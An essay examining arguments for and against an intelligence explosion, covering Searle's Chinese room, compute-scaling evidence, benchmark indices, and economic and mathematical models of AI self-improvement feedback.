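In 1999, Searle used his Chinese room argument against Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books. He replaced the Chinese questions with symbols for chess positions, so that a man who can't play chess wins games by looking up what to do. Searle thought that Deep Blue, which examined 200 million positions per second, similarly didn't know that its symbols stood for chess pieces. He granted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power for the sake of argument, but called them irrelevant to consciousness. He thought neural networks didn't avoid the objection, because a computer that manipulates symbols can carry out any computation a neural network can.

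Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which can't digest a pizza. He accepted that an artificial mind could in principle be made of something other than neurons, but he argued that it would need the brain's power to cause consciousness, and that no program provides this power by itself.

*RE* (Angelica, 2001), a message to a mailing list, quotes Kurzweil's claim that Searle's reasoning would also deny understanding to the human brain. No single neuron understands English, but the brain as a whole does, so perhaps the room as a whole understands Chinese even though the man inside it does not. Searle could reply that a brain does more than run a program, because its biology produces understanding as a stomach digests food. But although a simulated stomach digests nothing, a simulated calculator really does add numbers. The disagreement is about whether understanding is more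 like addition or digestion, and the Chinese room does not settle it.

Chalmers avoids the disagreement by stipulating, in a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, that intelligence is measured entirely by behavior, meaning the outputs a system produces or is disposed to produce. In his argument, he then predicts what the machines will do without taking a position on whether they have minds. Searle had already allowed for this sense of the word when he wrote that a calculator may be called more intelligent than a person at arithmetic because it gets better results, as long as nobody thinks it has a mental life.

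In his later reply to critics, Chalmers says the argument would also work if intelligence meant understanding, because an emulated human brain would have human-level understanding and engineers could improve on it. This will not persuade Searle, who denies that emulating a brain produces any understanding, so the behavioral definition is the better answer to him.

Good's argument requires only an explosion in the behavioral sense. Suppose the man in the room follows instructions for designing computer chips. He hands out a diagram he doesn't understand, and the engineers outside use it to build a chip better than any of their own. If the room can also produce a better book of instructions, the next room will produce even better designs. Searle's objection concerns only whether to call the result intelligence, so it gives no reason for this series to stop.

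Searle drew a stronger conclusion in his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes Searle's claim that such machines are not a real danger because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". But Deep Blue beat Kasparov even though, on Searle's own account, it had no desire to win.

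The objection matters much more for Kurzweil's other predictions. In the book Searle reviewed, Kurzweil expects people to copy their minds onto computers and live on as software. When the two argued about the review in letters to the magazine, Kurzweil wrote that objective measurement cannot penetrate subjective experience. If so, no test could show whether the copies were conscious. If Searle is right, the copies would talk and act like the people they replaced but experience nothing, and those people would not have survived.

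## Does more computing power bring proportionately more intelligence?

Searle granted Kurzweil's forecasts about computing power and denied only that they had anything to do with understanding. Even someone who cares only about what machines can do may doubt that a billion times more computing power means a billion times more intelligence. More computing has usually improved chess programs, weather forecasts and language models, but the amount of computing has grown much faster than most measures of their performance.

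### Speed and intelligence

Hutter argues that if an agent and its environment both run on a faster computer, the agent makes the same observations and takes the same actions in the same order. An outside observer sees everything happen sooner, but the agent's decisions are no better.

If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. Hutter suspects that this limits the benefit, since an agent can learn only so much from one observation. If only the environment speeds up, the agent has more information when it decides but less time to think.

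Walsh adapts Vinge's example of the fast-thinking dog and says that it would still be unlikely to play chess. He argues that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not replace. But the example only speeds up the same mind, and an engineer with more computing power can run a different program, such as a larger neural network. Walsh says that recent advances in speech recognition and computer vision came largely from bigger networks and more data, which needed more processing power.

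In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing system. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Once a program has human abilities, more computing power can make it run faster or allow more copies to run, but quality requires a better program. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually develop the others, so a large group of fast minds might design a better one.

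Hutter is less sure that more individuals bring more intelligence. An ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear tendency for decisions to improve as more individuals take part in them.

Whether extra copies help depends on how good they are and how someone combines their answers. Suppose a program answers yes-or-no questions, each attempt is independent of the others, and the majority decides:

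| Chance that one attempt is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 25% | 2% |

The same hundredfold increase in computing makes one program nearly perfect and the other nearly always wrong. Hutter accepts that more computing leads to better decisions if the algorithm uses it well. Many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, which produce better answers the longer they run, but on realistic learning problems their answers tend to stop improving before they reach the best possible result.

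### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared performance with computing power in five fields, using records going back as far as the 1950s.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
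| Temperature forecasts three days ahead | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |
| Predicting the shapes of proteins | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Finding oil (BP only) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by about the same amount, so steady progress requires exponentially more of it. The American weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

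Much of this follows from how quickly the required computation grows. If a chess player has ten possible moves each turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider a million. Doubling a weather model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

The evidence is uneven. The protein result rests on only five programs, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers that Thompson and colleagues checked reported how much computing they had used. The oil result comes from one company, BP, after they excluded three others with too little data or implausible records. It also allows for companies drilling the easy sites first, which lowered BP's success rate by about 14 points a year at any given level of computing power.

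The last column of the table combines the effects of hardware and software. Chess programs improved during the same decades as chess computers, so a statistical comparison can count gains from software as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the algorithmic changes that made the extra computing useful. They cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary personal computer of 1994, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him in 1997.

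Whether the improvement is linear also depends on the scale. Under the Elo system, a player with a 400-point rating advantage is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. The 242-point rating gain from ten times the computing power therefore multiplies this ratio by about four. Measured by this ratio, chess programs improved exponentially as computing power grew exponentially, but at a slower rate.

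### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) infers from these five fields that intelligence grows *sublinearly*, or less than proportionately, with computing power. He argues that proportional growth would have an absurd consequence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

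He argues that anyone who accepts that figure must say what "intelligence" means in it. They must also explain why a machine a few thousand times more intelligent than a person would have godlike powers, when a 33-millionfold increase did so little. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil's calculation for 2045, which treats computing power and intelligence as interchangeable. It is weaker against Good, who never claimed that they were proportional.

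Thorstad adds that if intelligence grows sublinearly with computing power, it can grow exponentially over time only if computing power grows faster than exponentially. This is true of some sublinear relationships but not others. In the table, computing power doubles every year. In the third column, each doubling adds one point of intelligence, and in the fourth, intelligence is the square root of computing power.

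| Year | Computing power | One point per doubling | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 256 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 32 |

Both relationships are sublinear. In the third column, intelligence grows steadily, and exponential growth would need a faster rise in computing power. In the fourth column, intelligence already grows exponentially, though it doubles every two years instead of every year. Thompson and colleagues likewise note that, in production generally, an exponentially growing input can overcome diminishing returns.

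The two columns rank the machines in the same order, so choosing between them again requires a reason to prefer one scale.

Thorstad invites believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure of performance that has consistently grown exponentially, and says nobody has named one. A year later METR published its time horizon, which has grown this way. This growth doesn't refute his claim that returns are less than proportionate, because computing power may have grown even faster.

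### Scaling laws

Researchers have studied the returns to computing most closely in language models. During training, a language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its *loss* measures how poorly it predicts. The loss for one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

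In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that loss falls as a power of training compute. If *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute, divided in the best way between a larger network and longer training, then

*L* is proportional to *C*^(−0.05).

To reduce the loss by 10%, a developer must multiply the compute by (1/0.9)^(1/0.05), or (1/0.9)²⁰, which is about 8.

| Reduction in loss | Increase in training compute |
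|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times |
| 10% | 8.2 times |
| 20% | 87 times |
| 50% | about 1 million times |

This formula would let the loss fall to zero, which cannot happen because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a minimum:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters in the network and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives a loss of about 1.94. An infinitely large network trained on the same text would remove only the middle term, lowering the loss to about 1.85. Computing power spent on size alone therefore soon stops helping unless the developer also finds more text. Thorstad similarly points out that in the leading scaling laws a shortage of one input can hold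 back progress.

He also counts these laws as evidence for sublinear growth, since loss improves much less than proportionately with compute. But loss doesn't measure capability directly. Most tokens are easy to predict, so a model can become much better at the rare, difficult ones while its average loss hardly changes. Loss also measures how well a model imitates human text, and a model that predicted students' essays perfectly would reproduce their mistakes.

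A small change in accuracy can have a large effect on longer tasks, too. Suppose that a calculation has 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of finishing correctly |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A model that improved from 90% to 99% would go from almost never finishing to usually finishing. Someone who tested only the final answer might think a new ability had appeared suddenly. Researchers call such jumps *emergent abilities*. Thorstad accepts that they occur, but he wants an argument that a series of them would lead to superintelligence. The table partly supports his caution, because the next tenfold reduction in errors helps much less.

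### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test tracks progress poorly over long periods, because early models all score near zero and later ones near 100%. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index.

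The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and α determines how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that together best fit the known scores. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

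For example, the programming test WeirdML and the ARC-AGI puzzles both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an index of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, where α is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, where α is 0.21.

The formula depends only on the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding the same number to both does not change the result. The index therefore has no true zero, like a chess rating. Its units are also arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

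According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Meanwhile, the training compute of leading models has grown exponentially. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been increasing four- to fivefold a year. This looks like the pattern Thompson and colleagues found, in which exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in performance.

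But the straight line may come from the formula. Suppose one replaced *C* with *K* = 2^(*C*/5), so that every five points doubled a model's capability, and replaced *D* with *Q* = 2^(*D*/5). The expected score would then be

*K*^*a* / (*K*^*a* + *Q*^*a*), where *a* = 5α/ln 2.

This gives exactly the same expected scores on every test, so no test result could favor one version over the other.

| Model | Released | Index | Relabelled, with GPT-4 as 1 |
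|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 27 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 153 |

The relabelled capability grows about sevenfold a year. The test scores don't require counting five points as a doubling either, and other choices could produce any exponential rate.

The choice of five has some outside support, though. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that when the index came out, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. It also warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. Forecasters can therefore describe the same models as improving exponentially in task length or steadily in index points.

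### Hardware or algorithms?

Developers have not relied on computing power alone. They have also found better ways to train, so that a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Ho and colleagues estimated the two effects with the formula

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training method. They used an earlier scale on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

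To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained in the same way. The Llama 3.1 models illustrate the method. The largest has 405 billion parameters and the smallest 8 billion, and Meta trained both on similar amounts of text, so the largest took about 50 times as much compute. The largest scores 129 on Epoch AI's index and the smallest about 115, although the smallest model's score could plausibly be anywhere from 104 to 121. The 50-fold increase in compute therefore added about 14 points, roughly what the best models now gain in a year.

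Ho and colleagues estimated *k* at 0.168 by averaging over three generations of Llama models. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 a year, and better algorithms accounted for about 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.25 matches the formula's result for 4.5 times as much compute (0.168 × ln 4.5 = 0.25). On this estimate, algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the progress and computing power contributed the rest.

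Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by an estimated factor of about six each year. However, the three generations gave very different results, and the plausible range runs from no reduction to 50-fold. Algorithms could contribute anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, so the split between hardware and software is very uncertain. The estimate also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to check.

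A more capable model does not always take more compute to train. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 138 on the index. GPT-5 scored 150 less than six months later. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less. For GPT-5, OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training, where a model practices solving problems and receives rewards for correct answers.

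GPT-5 also uses more computing power on each question. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was one of the first *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering and can correct a mistake or try another approach along the way. Before these models, the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6 points a year, less than half the later rate. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements. In Ho and colleagues' data, the acceleration appears slightly earlier, in April 2024. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases where none had occurred.

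Answer-time computing has diminishing returns too. The 172-fold increase in computing that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 only about halved the proportion of puzzles it failed. A developer also has to pay for extra reasoning each time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training once and can spread the expense over every user.

Reasoning models make it hard to say how much of the recent progress is due to hardware. Training a model to reason is an algorithmic improvement, but much of its value is that it lets the model use more computing power productively. A developer would gain little from the method without spare hardware, or from the hardware with only the earlier methods of generating an answer.

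### The bet on computing power

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computing power eventually outperform methods that depend on human knowledge of the problem. The success of language models strongly supports his argument. Developers improved them at many tasks at once without first working out how people do them. Epoch AI likewise expects that exponentially larger inputs can keep producing large advances in performance.

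That is some way short of proportionality. Ho and colleagues found that time horizons fit the formula

horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58).

Combined with their value of *k*, this makes the horizon proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.62 (3.69 × 0.168). If the training method stays the same, doubling the compute lengthens the horizon by about 54%, and doubling the horizon takes about three times as much compute. The separate values of *k* for the three generations give powers from 0.44 to 0.74, all less than 1. The fit to time horizons is good but not exact, and it is based on models released by 2025.

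Kurzweil's billionfold increase looks very different on the two scales. With *k* at 0.168, a billion times more training compute would raise capability by about 3.5, slightly more than three times the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It would also make time horizons about 380,000 times longer. Either result would be an enormous improvement, but not a billionfold one. Both estimates extend the formulas far beyond any model yet trained.

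The success of large models also does not confirm Kurzweil's expectation that falling prices would supply the computing power. If the price of computing halves every two to three years, as recent estimates suggest, a fixed budget buys only about 1.3 times as much each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so most of that growth must have come from higher spending and longer training runs. Companies cannot increase spending that fast indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed the whole economy. If spending and training time stopped growing, the yearly contribution of computing power on Ho and colleagues' scale would fall from 0.25 to about 0.05, and further progress would depend mostly on better algorithms.

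## Do gains in intelligence feed further gains?

If further progress depends mostly on better algorithms, it matters who designs them. Good expected machines to take over the design work and get better at it as they became more intelligent. Whether that produces an explosion depends on how much each gain in intelligence contributes to the next.

### The proportionality thesis

According to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best system it can create must be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can create. Good's conclusion depends on this premise or something like it, because even if every machine can improve on its designer, the improvements may be so slight that their total is small.

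Chalmers gives an example in which a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain is only about 21%. Drew McDermott raised the same possibility as an objection. Chalmers replied in 2012 that his argument defines each step as at least as large as the first. That answers McDermott's formal point but leaves open whether machines can keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers called this the key issue and was disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it.

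A teacher in one of his audiences suggested a parody of Good's argument. In it, a superteacher is someone taught to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One likely flaw is that a teacher who is 10% better doesn't produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, partly because pupils' brains have limited capacity. Machines may not share that limit, but Good's three sentences give no reason to think machine design differs from teaching in this way.

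Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He still finds the thesis plausible, because a 10% gain in intelligence might lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped near the highest possible intelligence. This second point is a good reason to expect that intelligence can exceed the human level, but we can't infer from it how hard higher levels would be to reach.

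### Three strengths of feedback

A simple equation separates the possible outcomes. Let *I* be intelligence, on a scale that allows multiplication, and suppose that machines do all the design work. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*r*,

where *k* sets the initial pace and *r* is the strength of the feedback. Doubling *I* makes improvement twice as fast if *r* is 1, four times as fast if *r* is 2, and only about 1.4 times as fast if *r* is 1/2. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year in every column.

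| Year | *r* = 1/2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | no value |

When *r* is below 1, intelligence keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls, here from 10% a year to less than 3% by year 50. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, as in the proportionality thesis with generations of equal length. When *r* is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity after 1/((*r* − 1)*k*) years. With *r* at 1.1 instead of 2, this would take a century.

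Weak feedback does not rule out superintelligence. Chalmers suggests that a hundred times human intelligence might count as AI++. Starting from 1, the middle column reaches 100 after 46 years. The left-hand column also reaches 100, but only after 180 years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Kurzweil himself considered the case of *r* above 1. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* includes the equation d*W*/d*t* = *W*^*a* for the growth of knowledge, and notes that any *a* above 1 leads to a singularity at a finite date. He rejected this case because matter and energy are finite, but those limits only mean that the equation must fail before *W* becomes infinite. It could still hold for long enough to produce an explosion.

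Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recalls asking Kurzweil why Moore's law should keep to its old trend once machines had a billion times the brain's computing power. Kurzweil answered that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that engineers are the ones who improve chips, so engineers who work much faster should produce a much faster trend.

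### Bostrom's model

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the feedback as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Bostrom uses *optimization power* for design effort, adjusted for its quality, and *recalcitrance* for the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that people supply constant optimization power and that the machine's own contribution grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would be exponential. To get faster growth, he assumes that recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles.

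Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model takes 7.5 months to double and 17.9 months to reach a thousand times its starting level, and that it becomes infinite after 18. These timings are easy to check. Let *x* be the machine's intelligence, set to 1 at the moment when it contributes as much design effort as people do. If people alone would double its intelligence every 18 months, then

d*x*/d*t* = *c* × *x* × (1 + *x*), where *c* = ln 2/18 per month.

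Inside the brackets, 1 is the human effort and *x* is the machine's. The solution is

*x*/(1 + *x*) = 2^(*t*/18 − 1), with *t* in months.

Intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, when the left-hand side is 2/3. It has grown a thousandfold after 17.97 months, and at exactly 18 months the left-hand side reaches 1, its value for infinite intelligence. Thorstad's figures are therefore right, but the 18 months start only once the machine is doing half the work.

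The result depends heavily on falling recalcitrance. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, intelligence would eventually grow by a nearly constant amount each month. Bostrom bases his assumption that recalcitrance falls on Moore's law and improvements in software. He supposes that a system's capacity has been doubling every 18 months under roughly constant effort, so each unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad answers that intelligence has not risen in step with hardware, and that the effort has been far from constant.

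### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad argues that believers in an intelligence explosion have the burden of proof. He calls such sustained growth an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before considering the specific evidence. Very fast growth often ends early. For example, world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and in a famous 1960 model, it became infinite by 2026. According to Thorstad, the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

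Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty new drugs being approved in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount, adjusted for inflation, led to fewer than one. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Companies kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more labor and capital to it. Thorstad thinks machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

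Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt that gains in intelligence will keep feeding further gains. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power supplies, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could speed up thousands of times overnight. Physics also limits particular technologies. Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot keep shrinking them for long.

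Chalmers supports proportionality partly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a relatively small difference in design capacity made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Intelligence is also not the same as design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. It is unclear, too, whether Turing's machines could design anything themselves. The criticism is convincing because one early success cannot show that returns stay high over many generations of machines.

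### What the fall in research productivity implies

The figures for chips are some of Thorstad's best evidence, but they can also support the other side. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity over that period means each doubling needed about 14% more research than the one before, since 1.14 to the power of 21.5 is roughly 18.

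Now suppose that machines do all the research and that each doubling of computing power makes them work twice as fast. Each doubling needs 1.14 times as much work as the last, so it takes 1.14/2, or 57%, as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next two take about 14 and 8 months, and the whole series adds up to less than five years. The intervals would shrink as long as each doubling made the machines more than 14% faster. Drug and crop research has no such feedback, because a better drug or crop doesn't speed up the search for the next one.

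This calculation treats chip research as pure thinking, though companies also need laboratories and factories. It also extends a historical trend into a period when transistors may approach the size of atoms. But it does show that falling research productivity can prevent an explosion only if it outweighs the growing productivity of the machines.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument is a general version of this one. The power of Intel's chips grew faster than the company's investment in making them, although its engineers' brains stayed the same. People have never been able to use agriculture, science or computing to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, but a machine could use its gains to improve its own mind. Yudkowsky argues that if improving chips were difficult enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers would have made much slower progress. A skeptic would have to believe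 that the work suddenly becomes harder just as machines take it over.

Yudkowsky also cites human evolution as evidence that intelligence did not become much harder to improve as it increased. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor, to *Homo erectus*. This argument is weaker, because it compares only two steps in a single line of descent and nobody knows how large either step was. Yudkowsky calls the comparison incredibly oversimplified but defends its conclusion.

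Yudkowsky has a better reply to the claim that an explosion is improbable from the start. He argues that the starting probability depends on what one compares the explosion with. The economist Robin Hanson compares a coming singularity with four earlier jumps in growth, brought about by animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimated that the next jump could make the economy double every week to month. Kurzweil uses Moore's law as the comparison, and some skeptics use failed prophecies of a new world. Yudkowsky distrusts all these comparisons and thinks people should study what causes the growth.

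The limits of physics also leave plenty of room for machines to outdo brains. Nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. In about 21 hours, a mind that thought a million times faster than a person could do as much thinking as a person who lived from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which ran in Chicago in 1942, to show how much a delay can matter. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next round, so the reaction grew. But about 0.6% of the neutrons were delayed, and without them the average would have been below 1. The reaction could not grow until the delayed neutrons arrived, so it took two minutes to double. With the same average and no delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth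 of a second.

A self-improving AI would likewise grow much faster if it could use its gains immediately. Yudkowsky expects the early gains to come from better programs on computers that the AI already has or can rent, so these gains wouldn't require new chip factories.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the *generation time*, which is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. He shows that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero, and that this is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Suppose that each generation doubles intelligence. If each one takes half as long as the last, as in the speed explosion, infinitely many fit into a finite time. If they instead take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so intelligence is finite on every date.

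Growth in the latter case is still enormous, with the hundredth doubling coming after about five years and the thousandth after about seven and a half. Over time the curve approaches double exponential growth, the form Kurzweil preferred. Ord points out that this kind of growth, which is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, has been neglected. Proving that growth can't reach infinity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

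The time needed for experiments may keep the generation time from shrinking. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates researchers who choose which hypothesis to test next. More intelligent researchers choose better, but a test takes the same time for everyone. Even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time with slow tests, compared with 9.4 with tests a hundred times faster. The advantage of intelligence is also limited. A researcher who picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses, is at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time.

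That ceiling depends on the simulation leaving out other benefits of intelligence. A more intelligent researcher might design one experiment that answers several questions, or work out an answer without an experiment. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. But training a large model can take months, no matter how quickly its designers think.

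### Can researchers replace computing power?

Faster or more numerous AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Economists therefore ask whether extra research labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. They measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is high when one input easily replaces another, as oil can often replace butter in cooking, and near zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like steering wheels and cars.

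A standard formula for research output, *Y*, is

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *L* is labor and *K* is computing power, both starting at 1. The table shows how output changes if AI multiplies labor while computing power stays the same.

| Research labor | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1 | 2.0 | 266 |

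With σ at 0.5, output can never more than double, however many researchers there are. With σ at 2, it has no ceiling.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Their baseline model suggests that labor and computing power are strong substitutes, so better software could drive an explosion without more chips. Their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, gives a σ of about zero. In that case, more labor would achieve little unless computing power also grew.

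The two models differ because they use different units for computing power. In an invented example, the price of computing relative to wages falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and a company responds by giving each researcher a hundred times as much computing power. This large shift toward the cheaper input implies a σ of 2, since 100 is the square of 10. But if the largest models also need a hundred times as much computing power as before, each researcher can run only as many full-sized experiments as before. A full-sized experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the company has not replaced any experiments with researchers, so the same records imply a σ of zero when computing power is counted in full-sized experiments.

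The right count depends on how often discoveries made with small models also work for large ones. Scaling laws help researchers predict which methods will work at larger sizes, but some methods help only at a certain size. Whitfill and Wu also had limited data on research computing and wages. Even with perfect data, they could not be sure what would happen with a thousand times as much research labor.

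Human labor could also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of progress. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In the paper's model, research tasks are complements, so extra work on the automated tasks cannot fully make up for a lack of work on the others. For example, if people must still do 10% of the work at their old speed, research can become at most about ten times faster, however efficient the AI is. Going much faster than that requires AI that can do some of the remaining human tasks. By design, the model omits shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

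### The evidence of 2026

World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats the whole dispute as a question of whether self-improvement outweighs diminishing returns. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues express these two effects as quantities that researchers could estimate. Better algorithms directly affect how easy it is to find more of them. They also have an indirect effect, because they make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find new algorithms. The strength of this indirect effect is the product of the strengths of its steps.

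Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability makes algorithmic progress 0.5% faster. The loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct effect contributes another 0.5, the total, which is *r* in the growth equation, is 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth slows in relative terms. If AI took over more of the research and the 0.5% became 0.75%, the total would be 1.1, enough for an explosion. Shortages of human labor, data or computing power would weaken the loop. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loops are not yet strong enough for runaway growth but are getting stronger.

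Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In one test, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Thorstad illustrates the same effect with a process in which one part doesn't speed up.

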